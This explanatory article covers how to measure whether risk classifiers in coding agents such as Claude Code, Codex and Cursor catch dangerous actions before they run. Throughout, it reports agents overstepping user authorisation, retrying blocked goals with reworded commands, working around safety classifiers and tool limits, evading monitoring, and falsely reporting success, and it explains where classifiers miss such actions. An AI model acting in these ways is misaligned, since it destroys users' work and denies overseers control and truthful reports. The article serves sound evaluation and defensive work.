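# Human approval of flagged AI actions: how to test whether the risk classifier catches the dangerous ones

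## How approval of flagged actions works, and the numbers that describe it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, open web pages and call other programs. It takes one step after another until it finishes a task or stops without finishing. Some of those steps can do damage, so agent makers let people approve a step before it runs. Approving every step is tedious because one session can bring dozens of requests, almost all for harmless steps. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns that people who must review everything end up approving requests without checking them, while an agent that nobody reviews has no limits.

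The usual compromise is a risk classifier, a model or set of rules that checks each proposed action and either flags it or lets it run. People then review at most the flagged actions. This saves a lot of attention, but any dangerous action the classifier fails to flag runs without human review. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the classifier needs to know how many dangerous actions get through, and how.

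### The paths of one action

A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code project, and it can exist on the programmer's own machine (a local branch) or on a server the whole team uses (a remote branch). The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 Anthropic engineering post, includes this case among several adapted from the company's internal incident log. Anthropic wants its classifier to block the deletion because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

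The deletion might never reach a classifier. Git, the program that manages branches, deletes a remote branch through a variant of its ordinary upload command, `git push`. A user who has told the agent to run every `git push` without asking has approved the deletion in advance. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide for Claude Code that even a narrow standing rule can let through a destructive argument that whoever wrote the rule did not foresee.

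If no rule applies, the classifier reads the command and may allow it. Whether it should depends more on what the user said than on the command. In a similar example from Anthropic's guide, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. A classifier that treats a general request as specific consent will let the deletion run. The user sees the same result as with the standing rule, since the branches disappear without an approval request, but the fix is to improve the classifier rather than narrow the rule.

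If the classifier flags the command, the simplest design is to pause until a person approves or rejects it. The other common design is to block the command and send the refusal back to the agent, usually with a reason. The agent might then delete only local branches, or ask the user which ones to remove.

### What deployed systems do with a flagged action

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name that prompts the user directly for approval. Its "action guard" starts from a label the developer gives each type of action. Uploading a file is always irreversible, clicking a button is maybe irreversible, and scrolling a page is never irreversible. The guard requires the user's approval for every "always" action and runs every "never" action without it. For each "maybe" action, a language model reads the proposal and determines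 whether the user must approve it.

The toolkit documented in Strands Agents' *strands.vended_interventions.hitl.hitl* gives developers much the same design ready-made, with an optional classifier that sends only risky tool calls to a human. Developers can also let that person answer "trust", after which the classifier stops examining calls to that tool for the rest of the session, whatever their arguments.

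Claude Code's auto mode works the other way round, blocking first. It sorts actions into three tiers:

- Standing rules and a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, settle the easy cases.
- Edits inside the project folder run without a check, because version control keeps them open to later review.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project.

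Anthropic's current product documentation describes the same order, with some exceptions. Changes to certain protected files, such as Git's own records and the scripts that run when a terminal opens, go to the classifier even if a standing rule would allow them. Recognised commands to delete the home folder or the root of the file system skip the classifier by default. In a terminal, the system asks the user about these commands and refuses them if nobody answers within two minutes.

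The classifier has two stages. In the first, a model gives a single yes-or-no answer under an instruction to err towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the second stage rereads the same material and reasons step by step before giving a verdict. An action stays flagged only if both stages flag it. The second stage can therefore remove false alarms, but it can't catch a dangerous action that the first stage passed, and it wrongly clears some dangerous actions that the first stage flagged.

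AWS advises against letting a language model make the final decision on risk if it reads the same untrusted content as the request, because text on a hostile web page could cause it to give a low rating. It recommends using fixed rules for that decision. Anthropic does use a language model, but limits what it reads. In the March design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. In the branches case, it would receive the request and the delete command without the agent's reasons for thinking the deletion was fine.

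When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. In March, Anthropic had unattended runs end at that point because there was no user to prompt. According to the current documentation, the action does not run and the agent keeps working. The default classifier model has also changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the March test results were measured on an earlier system.

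OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and the network addresses it can contact. Its Auto-review mode checks only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and went unreviewed. A separate agent reviewed the other 720, each of which would have interrupted someone under manual approval. It approved 713 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

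Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the Codex reviewer reads tool outputs, and it can look up missing context. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation page, Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may deny it again.

Cursor, another programming tool, tries an allowlist first, then a sandbox, then a classifier. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that they did not want the classifier to become "another approval prompt generator". The classifier blocked about 4% of the actions it reviewed, and about 7% of chats had at least one interruption. According to *Run Modes*, Cursor's current documentation, the agent can try something else after a block. The user gets a prompt only if the agent concludes that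 the action makes sense despite the classifier's verdict, so the model that proposed the action partly determines whether a person is asked about it.

Blocking first is now common. Alibaba's Qwen Code has a similar two-stage classifier, described in *Auto Mode*, with hard rules that apply before it. In April 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reported that 15 of 21 production agent systems used approval at the moment of action and that none screened those approvals by risk. The second finding no longer holds. Cursor made its classifier mode the recommended default in May. Anthropic announced the same step for most of its individual and team plans in August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and current versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan.

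The classifier needs the same tests whether every flag goes to a person or to the agent, because in both designs a missed action runs without anyone looking at it. A false alarm interrupts the person in the first design, but usually just makes the agent retry once in the second.

### Four counts and the measures built on them

Suppose a classifier checks 10,000 proposed actions, and someone later determines which were dangerous. An action counts as dangerous here if, under a written definition, the system should have held it back. Each action falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it was dangerous and whether the classifier flagged it. The numbers here are invented.

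| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 8 | 92 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,898 | 9,900 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Five measures come straight from these counts.

| Measure | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---:|
| Prevalence | share of all proposed actions that are dangerous | 10 / 10,000 = 0.1% |
| Recall | of the dangerous actions the classifier sees, the share it flags | 8 / 10 = 80% |
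| Miss rate | one minus recall | 2 / 10 = 20% |
| False-alarm rate | of the harmless actions the classifier sees, the share it flags | 92 / 9,990 = 0.92% |
| Precision | of the flagged actions, the share that are dangerous | 8 / 100 = 8% |

Many publications, including Anthropic's, call the miss rate the false-negative rate and the false-alarm rate the false-positive rate. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that go unflagged, so a miss rate of 20% means that one dangerous action in five gets through. The share of unflagged actions that are dangerous is much lower, at 2 of 9,900, or 0.02%. It is low mostly because dangerous actions are rare. Even with no classifier, only 0.1% of the actions that run would be dangerous.

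Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, fails for the same reason. The classifier in the table is right about 8 dangerous and 9,898 harmless actions, so its accuracy is 99.06%. A classifier that flags nothing would be wrong about all 10 dangerous actions and right about all 9,990 harmless ones, so its accuracy would be 99.9%. It scores higher despite catching nothing because accuracy gives a missed dangerous action the same weight as a needless interruption, and harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1.

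Recall on its own is just as easy to game. A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 100%, but it leaves the user with 10,000 approval requests, as many as with no classifier. Most classifiers flag an action when its risk score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more dangerous actions, but also more harmless ones, so recall means little without the false-alarm rate measured at the same threshold.

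Precision behaves differently from the other two rates, because it depends on how common dangerous actions are:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

If the same classifier, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, screens 10,000 actions of which 100 are dangerous, it flags 80 of those and about 91 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Precision rises from 8% to about 47% only because dangerous actions are more common. Precision measured on a test with many dangerous actions therefore doesn't predict what share of flags will be false alarms in ordinary use. A user who rejects hardly any of the flagged actions may also wrongly conclude that the classifier is poor, when a fairly good classifier can have 8% precision if dangerous actions are rare.

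The totals at the right of the table are easy to get, since any system can count its own flags. Sorting the actions into dangerous and harmless takes more work. OpenAI's snapshot of 720 reviews gives the totals, 7 denied and 713 approved, but not recall, because measuring recall would require someone to examine the 713 approvals and find any that should have been denied. Cursor's 4% has the same limitation. A low blocking rate is equally consistent with a classifier that handles a safe agent well and one that misses most dangerous actions.

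### From recall to the stop rate

The table leaves out every action that ran without a classifier reading it, and it stops before anyone has answered a request. Two more measures fill those gaps. Reach is the share of dangerous actions that come before the classifier at all. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions shown to a human reviewer that the reviewer rejects. Multiplying them with recall gives the stop rate, the share of all dangerous actions that the whole arrangement stops:

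stop rate = reach × recall × catch rate

Suppose the agent in the example also took 2,000 actions under standing rules, and 2 of those were dangerous. There are now 12 dangerous actions among 12,000, so prevalence is still one in 1,000. Ten of the 12 reached the classifier, a reach of 83%. The classifier flagged 8 of those 10, a recall of 80%. A person received all 8 requests, approved 2 by mistake and rejected 6, a catch rate of 75%. The stop rate is 10/12 × 8/10 × 6/8 = 6/12, so the system stops only 50% of dangerous actions even though the classifier's recall is 80%.

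The fractions cancel because each share applies only to what the previous step left over. So recall must be measured on the kinds of dangerous action that reach the classifier, and the catch rate on the kinds that the classifier flags. A reviewer who rejects every blatant attack in a training exercise may catch a smaller share of the dangerous actions flagged in real work.

The stop rate is the product of the three shares, so it can't be higher than the smallest one. In the example, a perfect classifier would raise the stop rate to only 62.5%, because the reviewer would still approve a quarter of the dangerous requests and two actions would still bypass review. Adding a perfect reviewer would raise it to 83%, and any further increase would require changing the standing rules.

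Reach deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because users create gaps in it for convenience. Anthropic found that in June 2026, 5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had a standing rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which in practice allow nearly as much. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on, because the commands they allow would otherwise skip the classifier. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox.

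Reach can be high even when the share of reviewed actions is low. Auto-review checks 7.2% of the actions in OpenAI's snapshot, but its reach could be close to 100% if the sandbox makes the other 92.8% harmless. That depends on what is in the sandbox, because a sandboxed agent can still ruin the files it has permission to edit. Trębacz and colleagues concede that a model hiding its intentions might act within the sandbox in ways that Auto-review never checks.

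In products like Magentic-UI, reach and recall are hard to separate, because the developer's "never irreversible" label could be treated as a standing rule or as part of the classifier. Either choice works, as long as a dangerous action with the wrong label counts as a failure in exactly one of the two measures. Leaving it out of both would overstate the stop rate.

For systems that block first, the last factor must also count the dangerous actions that the agent gives up after a block, since no reviewer can then approve them by mistake. Suppose the agent gives up 4 of the 8 flagged dangerous actions, and a reviewer rejects 3 of the other 4. The system has stopped 7 of the 8, so 7/8 replaces the catch rate, and the stop rate rises from 50% to 58%.

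That gain is real only if the agent gives up. OpenAI instructs a refused agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround, and Anthropic gives a similar instruction. If the agent ignores this and tries to delete the remote branches with a differently worded command, the classifier must catch that command too. If the classifier misses it, the branches are deleted, but a tester who counts only the first refusal will still record a success.

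## Defining which actions the classifier must catch

A classifier's recall depends on which actions testers call dangerous. Suppose a classifier flags every command that would destroy a production database but does not flag an agent's deletion of a colleague's old test files. Its recall is 100% if only destroying databases counts as dangerous, but the same verdicts could give a recall of 50% if deleting the test files counts too. Testers therefore need a written definition before they collect any cases, and readers of the recall figure need to see it.

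### Harmful effects and missing permission

Some definitions of a dangerous action depend only on what the action does. OpenAI, for example, says Auto-review should block sending private data or credentials to untrusted destinations, probing for credentials, weakening security broadly or persistently, and destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage. Under other definitions, an action is dangerous if it goes beyond what the user authorised, even if it does little harm.

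The same command can be dangerous under one definition and acceptable under the other. For example, `git push origin --delete old-login` removes the branch `old-login` from a team's server. The damage depends on whether someone had already merged the branch, adding its work to the project's main branch, while permission depends on what the user asked for.

| | The server held the only copy of the work | Someone had already merged the work |
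|---|---|---|
| User asked to delete `old-login` from the server | harmful, authorised | harmless, authorised |
| User asked to tidy local branches | harmful, unauthorised | harmless, unauthorised |

A definition based on effects marks the left column as dangerous, while one based on permission marks the bottom row. The two definitions give different labels in two of the four cases. The command is identical in all four, so a classifier needs information about the branch or the request to get either label right.

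Neither definition works well alone. A definition based only on effects will make the classifier block deletions that users explicitly ordered, and one based only on permission fills the test with trivial oversteps. For example, Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, include a scenario in which the user asks only questions, such as "why is this slow?", and check whether the agent changes anything. An agent that edits the slow function has exceeded its instructions, but the user can undo the edit in seconds.

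Deployed systems usually combine the two. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, Auto-review can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk actions with enough user authorisation. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026) describes a further grade, "critical", which the reviewer always denies. Anthropic has its classifier check an action against more than twenty block rules, then against a list of exceptions, and then against what the user authorised. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the organisation, even if the user asks.

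A tester can handle all of these policies by recording two labels for each action, one for effects and one for permission, and applying the policy to them to get the final label. If the policy changes, the tester can recalculate recall without rereading every case. *Jev-Guard* (2026) also separates the two judgements in a working guardrail. An "unsafe" diagnosis there is only a warning, and a separate step determines whether the action runs, because an action such as saving a phishing email may be right during an authorised investigation.

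The permission label needs more detail than "outside the request". Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, borrow three attributes from a US government model of access control: the action, the object and the environment. A request to "delete the old one" specifies the action but leaves the object open. They also separate two ways an agent can overstep: acting on the wrong target, and using a broader or more destructive operation than the task needs. They gave coding agents harmless but often vague instructions, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where an agent acted, it overstepped in at least one of these ways. A definition that ignores permission would leave out many of those actions.

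Users also differ in which actions they want to approve. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, treats task authorisation and personal preference as separate standards, because someone who asks an agent to book an airport ride may still want to confirm the payment. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, label the same routine write "execute" by default and "ask" for a user whose profile requires confirmation of such writes. If a product serves both kinds of user, the definition has to state whose preferences count.

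### Grades of severity

A single recall figure gives a deleted scratch file the same weight as a deleted customer database. Suppose a test contains 100 dangerous actions, 90 minor and 10 severe, and the classifier flags 88 of the minor ones and 2 of the severe ones. Its recall is 90% overall but 20% for severe actions.

Reporting recall for each grade avoids this, provided the grades have concrete descriptions. Anthropic reviewed real sessions using a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, 7 is damage as serious as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Lim and Neo likewise score an action's consequences and its distance from the user's mandate separately, each from 1 to 10.

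Severity grades can also help explain a drop in recall. Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on synthetic prompt injections, which are hostile instructions placed in text the agent reads. Recall was 99.3% for attacks that ran remote code, stole secrets or uploaded data, but fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. They report that Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with the rating.

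If the researchers were right, some of those cases should have been graded low or not counted as dangerous at all. Testers can establish this safely by grading every case before running the classifier. If they reconsider only the misses, they will remove some trivial misses from the count but leave in equally trivial catches, which raises recall without improving the classifier.

Severity can change how often a classifier catches out-of-scope actions and how often it blocks authorised ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 server-administration tasks with deliberately vague requests. Half concern low-impact settings, such as a development queue, and half high-impact ones, such as a production queue. Claude Code's auto mode let through 88.1% of out-of-scope actions in the low-impact settings and 74.7% in the high-impact ones,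 counting file edits that never reached the classifier. It also blocked more authorised actions, 9.2% in the low-impact settings and 34.8% in the high-impact ones. The false-alarm rate therefore needs to be broken down by severity too, because a classifier that blocks more of everything in production could otherwise appear better at identifying dangerous actions.

### When nobody has stated the rule

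Permission labels raise a harder problem when the request omits the restriction that makes an action unauthorised. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the AmPermBench tasks and on 244 prompt-injection cases from another benchmark, and recorded each action submitted to each product's classifier and the verdict. They configured Codex to require approval for commands that change something, even inside the sandbox.

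Each task's reference answer defined which objects the agent could change. An action counted as out of scope if it named any object outside that set, whatever the classifier decided. On the AmPermBench tasks, the agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions and 217 authorised ones.

The classifiers missed most of the out-of-scope actions, approving 54% in Claude Code (13 of 24), 80% in Qwen Code (28 of 35) and 93% in Codex (78 of 84). They were also poor at distinguishing out-of-scope actions from authorised ones. Codex blocked 7% of out-of-scope actions and 10% of authorised ones, and Qwen Code blocked 20% and 31%. The difference in blocking rates was not significant for any of the three products.

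Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the recorded actions, without running them, and changed one condition at a time. Stronger models did not help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24 with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because that model refused all 197 second-stage requests and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Adding information did not reduce misses either. The researchers ran nine models in ten settings under a common procedure, and the pooled miss rate was 58% with the usual inputs, 62% with tool outputs added, and 59% when the current owner and status of each object were also added.

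The explanation is that for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that the action broke appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool outputs. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets. The reference answer permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the classifier approved the deletion.

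To test this explanation, the researchers added one sentence to each request specifying the permitted environment, owner and component, for example development files that belong to Alex and are part of the login component. They did not list the permitted files, so the classifier still had to work out whether each target qualified.

| Classifier | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-alarm rate, original request | False-alarm rate, scope stated |
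|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for the original requests differ slightly from the earlier ones because the classifiers judged the same actions again. Codex has a range because the researchers ran its scope comparison twice. Every reduction was statistically significant except Codex's drop in false alarms (p = 0.057). In the common procedure, stating the scope cut the pooled miss rate from 58% to 9%. Tool outputs helped once the rules were included, cutting the miss rate further to 2%.

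Gaps in the specification may well have caused the original misses. The labels depended on restrictions that the classifiers had never received, and a careful person given the same request might also have approved the deletion. Excessive leniency alone can't explain the results, because a stricter classifier would catch more out-of-scope actions but also raise more false alarms. Stating the rules reduced both misses and false alarms, as one would expect if missing information was the problem.

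The argument against the classifiers is that a vague request is itself a reason to stop. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A classifier following that policy could stop the deletion of the experiment files without knowing whose files the user meant. Anthropic's review of misses supports this argument. In most of them, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent, such as one earlier approval of a similar action.

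That stricter policy would also hold back many of the 217 authorised actions, because equally vague requests produced them. Those blocks are false alarms under Yang and colleagues' labels, but they would be correct if the definition told the classifier to hold any destructive action whose target the request leaves open. If the written definition includes that rule, the classifiers failed to apply it. If it relies on an ownership restriction that nobody gave them, the fix is to state the restriction.

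The experiment gives only limited support to either argument. All the misses come from one benchmark, which was designed to be ambiguous, so 54% to 93% is not an estimate for ordinary work. The added sentences were complete and correct because they came from the reference answers, but users' own rules may not be. Yang and colleagues did not test partial or mistaken rules, or attackers who adapt to refusals. Even with perfect rules, some misses remained, partly because Codex approved some actions it had rated as poorly authorised but limited in impact.

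The rules also changed what the agents did. When the researchers reran all 128 tasks on each product with the scope stated from the start, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Those reruns can't measure recall because they contain no dangerous actions to catch. A deployer should therefore test the classifier on requests as users write them, to measure how well it handles vague instructions, and again with the rules stated, to measure whether it can apply them.

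### Testing both sides of a permission

A classifier that applies authorisation rules must also let permitted actions through. The cleanest test keeps the action fixed and changes only the permission. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 50 scenarios, each with one operation in four contexts. Two contexts permit the operation and two forbid it, so a guardrail that blocks everything gets half of them wrong. For example, a refund is allowed while a delegation is active and forbidden after someone revokes the delegation.

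They tested eight guardrail configurations on 40 of the scenarios (160 contexts). Two of these configurations, a general model with 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, were right every time. A guardrail built to detect harmful content allowed every permitted operation but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones, so screening for harmful content was a poor substitute for checking permission. On a second set of 1,215 requests, taken from public examples for access-control software, Safeguard wrongly denied 174 of the 767 permitted requests, while the general model wrongly denied 10.

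On that set, adding Safeguard as a second reviewer behind the general model prevented one wrong approval but vetoed 171 permitted requests. Measured by recall alone, the pair would look better than the general model alone.

Jing and colleagues also found blocks that involved no judgement. In one run, they asked a small model to give its reasons in a structured format, and the system blocked the operation whenever it couldn't read the answer. The system stopped all 80 forbidden operations, a recall of 100%, but the model had denied only 22 of them. The system blocked the other 58 because the output was unreadable. Only 10 of the 80 permitted operations went ahead. When the researchers forced the output into a valid format, the same model still stopped all 80 forbidden operations and let through 71 of the permitted ones. A test log should therefore record whether each block came from a verdict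 or an error.

*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the models that drive agents, with no separate classifier. Each of its 135 pairs consists of two cases that differ in one field, such as whether the system has verified a document's author. A model passes a pair only if it acts in one case and refuses in the other. Ten models passed 5.8% of pairs on average when they couldn't see the field. When they were given labels on the source of each document and a list of the user's permissions, they passed 49% but still failed to carry out 37% of the authorised requests.

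### What counts as one miss

Two testers who agree on every label can still report different recall if they count actions differently. For example, Anthropic treats a chain of shell commands joined by `&&` as one action, so deleting five branches counts as one dangerous action if the agent chains the commands and five if it makes separate calls.

Counting actions also lets a few tasks dominate. In AmPermBench, Ji and colleagues recorded 115 unsafe actions that auto mode allowed, and 78 of them came from one of the four kinds of task. Counting tasks instead measures how many end with an out-of-scope change. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, 42% of Codex's tasks (54 of 128) did, while its classifier missed 93% of out-of-scope actions. A user deciding whether to delegate a task may care more about the task figure, but it depends on how often the agent oversteps as well as on the classifier's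 errors.

Some tests count a whole session as caught if the classifier rejects anything in it. Trębacz and colleagues report 96.1% recall on one benchmark by this rule. The rule suits an attack that fails unless every step succeeds, but it overstates the classifier's performance when each step does its own damage. If a session has five harmful steps and the classifier has an independent 50% chance of catching each one, it rejects at least one step in 97% of sessions, although on average half of the harmful steps still run.

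Anthropic counted by session when it compared auto mode with manual approval. Of the manual-approval sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions. These percentages can't be converted into a miss rate per action, because they don't include the dangerous actions that the classifier blocked.

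Retries make the choice of unit more important. Anthropic reported in March that its classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. If an agent tries for the same outcome three times, and each attempt has an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − (1 − 0.17)³ = 1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

The classifier's miss rate per action is still 17%, but the user loses the branches in 43% of such sessions. Three attempts is realistic because Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row.

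Real attempts are not independent. If the classifier always gave the same verdict on the same goal, the chance that one gets through would stay at 17% however often the agent retried. But verdicts vary. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's classifier judge the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. The chance can also exceed 43% if the agent uses the reason for a refusal to find wording that passes. However, many agents don't persist. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex reached an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials.

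A tester can follow each dangerous outcome to the end of the session rather than guess. The tester can then calculate the classifier's recall from the action-level record and use the session-level record to check whether the outcome happened anyway.

### Who decides the labels

A mechanical rule gives the most repeatable labels. AmPermBench derives the permitted targets from the ticket number, owner and environment, so anyone who applies the rule gets the same list. Matching each recorded action to that list still required judgement, and Ji and colleagues used a language model for it. A person checked 50 of the model's labels and agreed with 44. Some disagreements were about edits with no clear target. In others, the action affected a permitted target, and the labels differed on whether editing a file instead of using the proper command made it unsafe. The written definition did not cover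 that question, so the remedy is to amend the definition and relabel all similar cases.

Actions drawn from real incidents are already labeled. Anthropic's 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Those labels reflect what users objected to, but they leave out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

Chen and colleagues needed 9,203 labelled actions to train and test Safety Sentry, a model that chooses between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. They wrote a rubric with 14 triggers:

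- Four lead to "execute", such as a read that changes nothing.
- Five lead to "ask", such as a payment with no amount or a file name that matches two files.
- Five lead to "refuse" whatever the user wants, such as destroying audit records.

Two language models independently labelled each action and gave a trigger and a reason. They saw the earlier steps but not what happened afterwards, so a reckless action could not look safe just because it happened to cause no harm. The researchers settled the disagreements. They also reviewed the entire test set and reported 92% agreement there. This review is important because two language models can make the same mistake, and then there is no disagreement to reveal it. With agreement at 92%, small differences between classifiers that score above 90% on these labels may mean little, since some of the remaining errors may be disputes about the right answer.

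Researchers usually report agreement between human labellers as kappa or alpha, which correct for the agreement expected by chance. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Yan had three people label 120 tools by the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and whether the effects reach other people, money or the physical world. Agreement was high, with an alpha of 0.88 for the type of action and a kappa of 0.89 for the other two. But the labellers read only each tool's name, description and input format. They agreed about what the tools appeared to do, and a misleading description would have misled all three.

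A language model can also label the same tool differently from one run to the next. Yan had a model classify 10 difficult and 10 clear tools ten times each. The action labels changed for five of the difficult tools and none of the clear ones. Repeating the labelling is therefore an easy way to find the cases that need human review.

In Jing and colleagues' study, three security experts agreed on the labels for 186 of 200 contexts, a kappa of 0.91. They discussed the other 14 and changed the majority label in 3. Two contexts still had no definite answer under a stricter reading of who had issued an approval, so the researchers also reported results without them. Lim and Neo have their judge models mark a verdict as a "tough call" when the action is close to the boundary of what the user allowed.

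Keeping such a mark lets evaluators publish recall with and without the disputed actions, to show how much the result depends on them. Suppose labellers agree that 50 actions are dangerous and the classifier flags 40 of them, a recall of 80%. They can't agree on another 10, of which the classifier flags 3. If those 10 count as dangerous, recall falls to 43 of 60, or 72%.

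## Building the test set

Testers need dangerous actions to measure recall and harmless ones to measure the false-alarm rate. Almost all agent actions are harmless, so dangerous ones are scarce. Testers take them from incident records, write their own, give agents vague tasks that are likely to make them overstep, or hire outsiders to attack the system. The same classifier can score very differently on actions from each of these sources.

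### Recorded incidents

The 52 real actions in Anthropic's March test came from employees' sessions in which Claude Code went beyond what the user had authorised while trying to do the user's task. The first stage of the classifier missed 6.6% of them (probably an average over several runs, since no whole number of actions out of 52 rounds to 6.6%). The full two-stage system missed 17%, or 9 of 52, so the second stage cleared about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged.

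The 17% is more useful to a deployer than most published figures because an agent attempted these actions during ordinary work. But it covers only actions that somebody noticed. An overstep that looked routine is missing from the set if an employee approved it without reading it and nobody reviewed it later.

Those unnoticed actions may also be harder for a classifier, since whatever made them look routine to the employee could also mislead a model. Suppose the same sessions contained 20 more dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier would catch half of them. Its recall would then be 74% (53 of 72) instead of 83%. True recall could also be higher than 83%, because a classifier doesn't get tired or click through prompts. Collecting more incidents the same way would not show whether 83% is too high or too low.

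Searching sessions that nobody complained about can find dangerous actions that users missed. Zhang (2026) did this for the research organisation Transluce in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Across 8,600 real coding sessions, about 2% contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained severe cases of overstating success. Only some of these can become test cases for a risk classifier, because it checks actions rather than statements. A classifier could hold back an agent's attempt to merge code into a project's main branch without permission. If an agent deletes a test and then reports it as converted, the classifier would check only the deletion, not the false report. A tester with less traffic can draw a random sample of sessions and have people read them in full against the written definition, without seeing the classifier's verdicts.

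The classifier's own log of blocked actions is a poor source of test cases for measuring recall. A test made only of these cases would give a recall of about 100%, because the classifier has already blocked them all. For example, Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company, including an attempt to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs). Such cases are still useful for checking that a new version blocks what the old one did.

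Recorded incidents take little effort to write up but a long time to collect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At that rate, 10,000 completions would contain fewer than one such case on average.

The cases also age. Anthropic's March examples include deleted branches, a leaked access token and attempted changes to a production database. By October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed other kinds:

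- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits on a web-fetching tool

High recall on the March actions would be weak evidence about any of these. Even a few new incidents are useful, because they show which categories the rest of the test set lacks.

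### Synthetic cases

Testers can fill those gaps by writing cases or having a language model generate them. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send data to places it should not go, many of them obfuscated. The first stage missed 1.8% of them and the full system missed 5.7%, a third of its miss rate on real oversteps. The full system probably did better on the synthetic cases because sending credentials to an unknown address is wrong almost regardless of what the user asked for, whereas most of the misses on real actions came from misjudging consent. A set of synthetic leaks therefore tests whether the classifier recognises one kind of harm, but tests little of its ability to judge what a user intended.

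Trębacz and colleagues also used synthetic cases, because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic oversteps, which covered unintended data transfer, weakened security and irreversible operations. It caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack, but 90.2% overall.

Recall on the other categories alone must have been below 90.2%, since adding them pulled the average down to that level. The exact figure depends on how many cases they contributed, which OpenAI does not publish. Recall on them was about 81% if they made up half of the full set, and about 63% if they made up a quarter. The researchers considered many of the misses minor, which may excuse much of the shortfall, but readers can't judge how much without the number of cases in each category.

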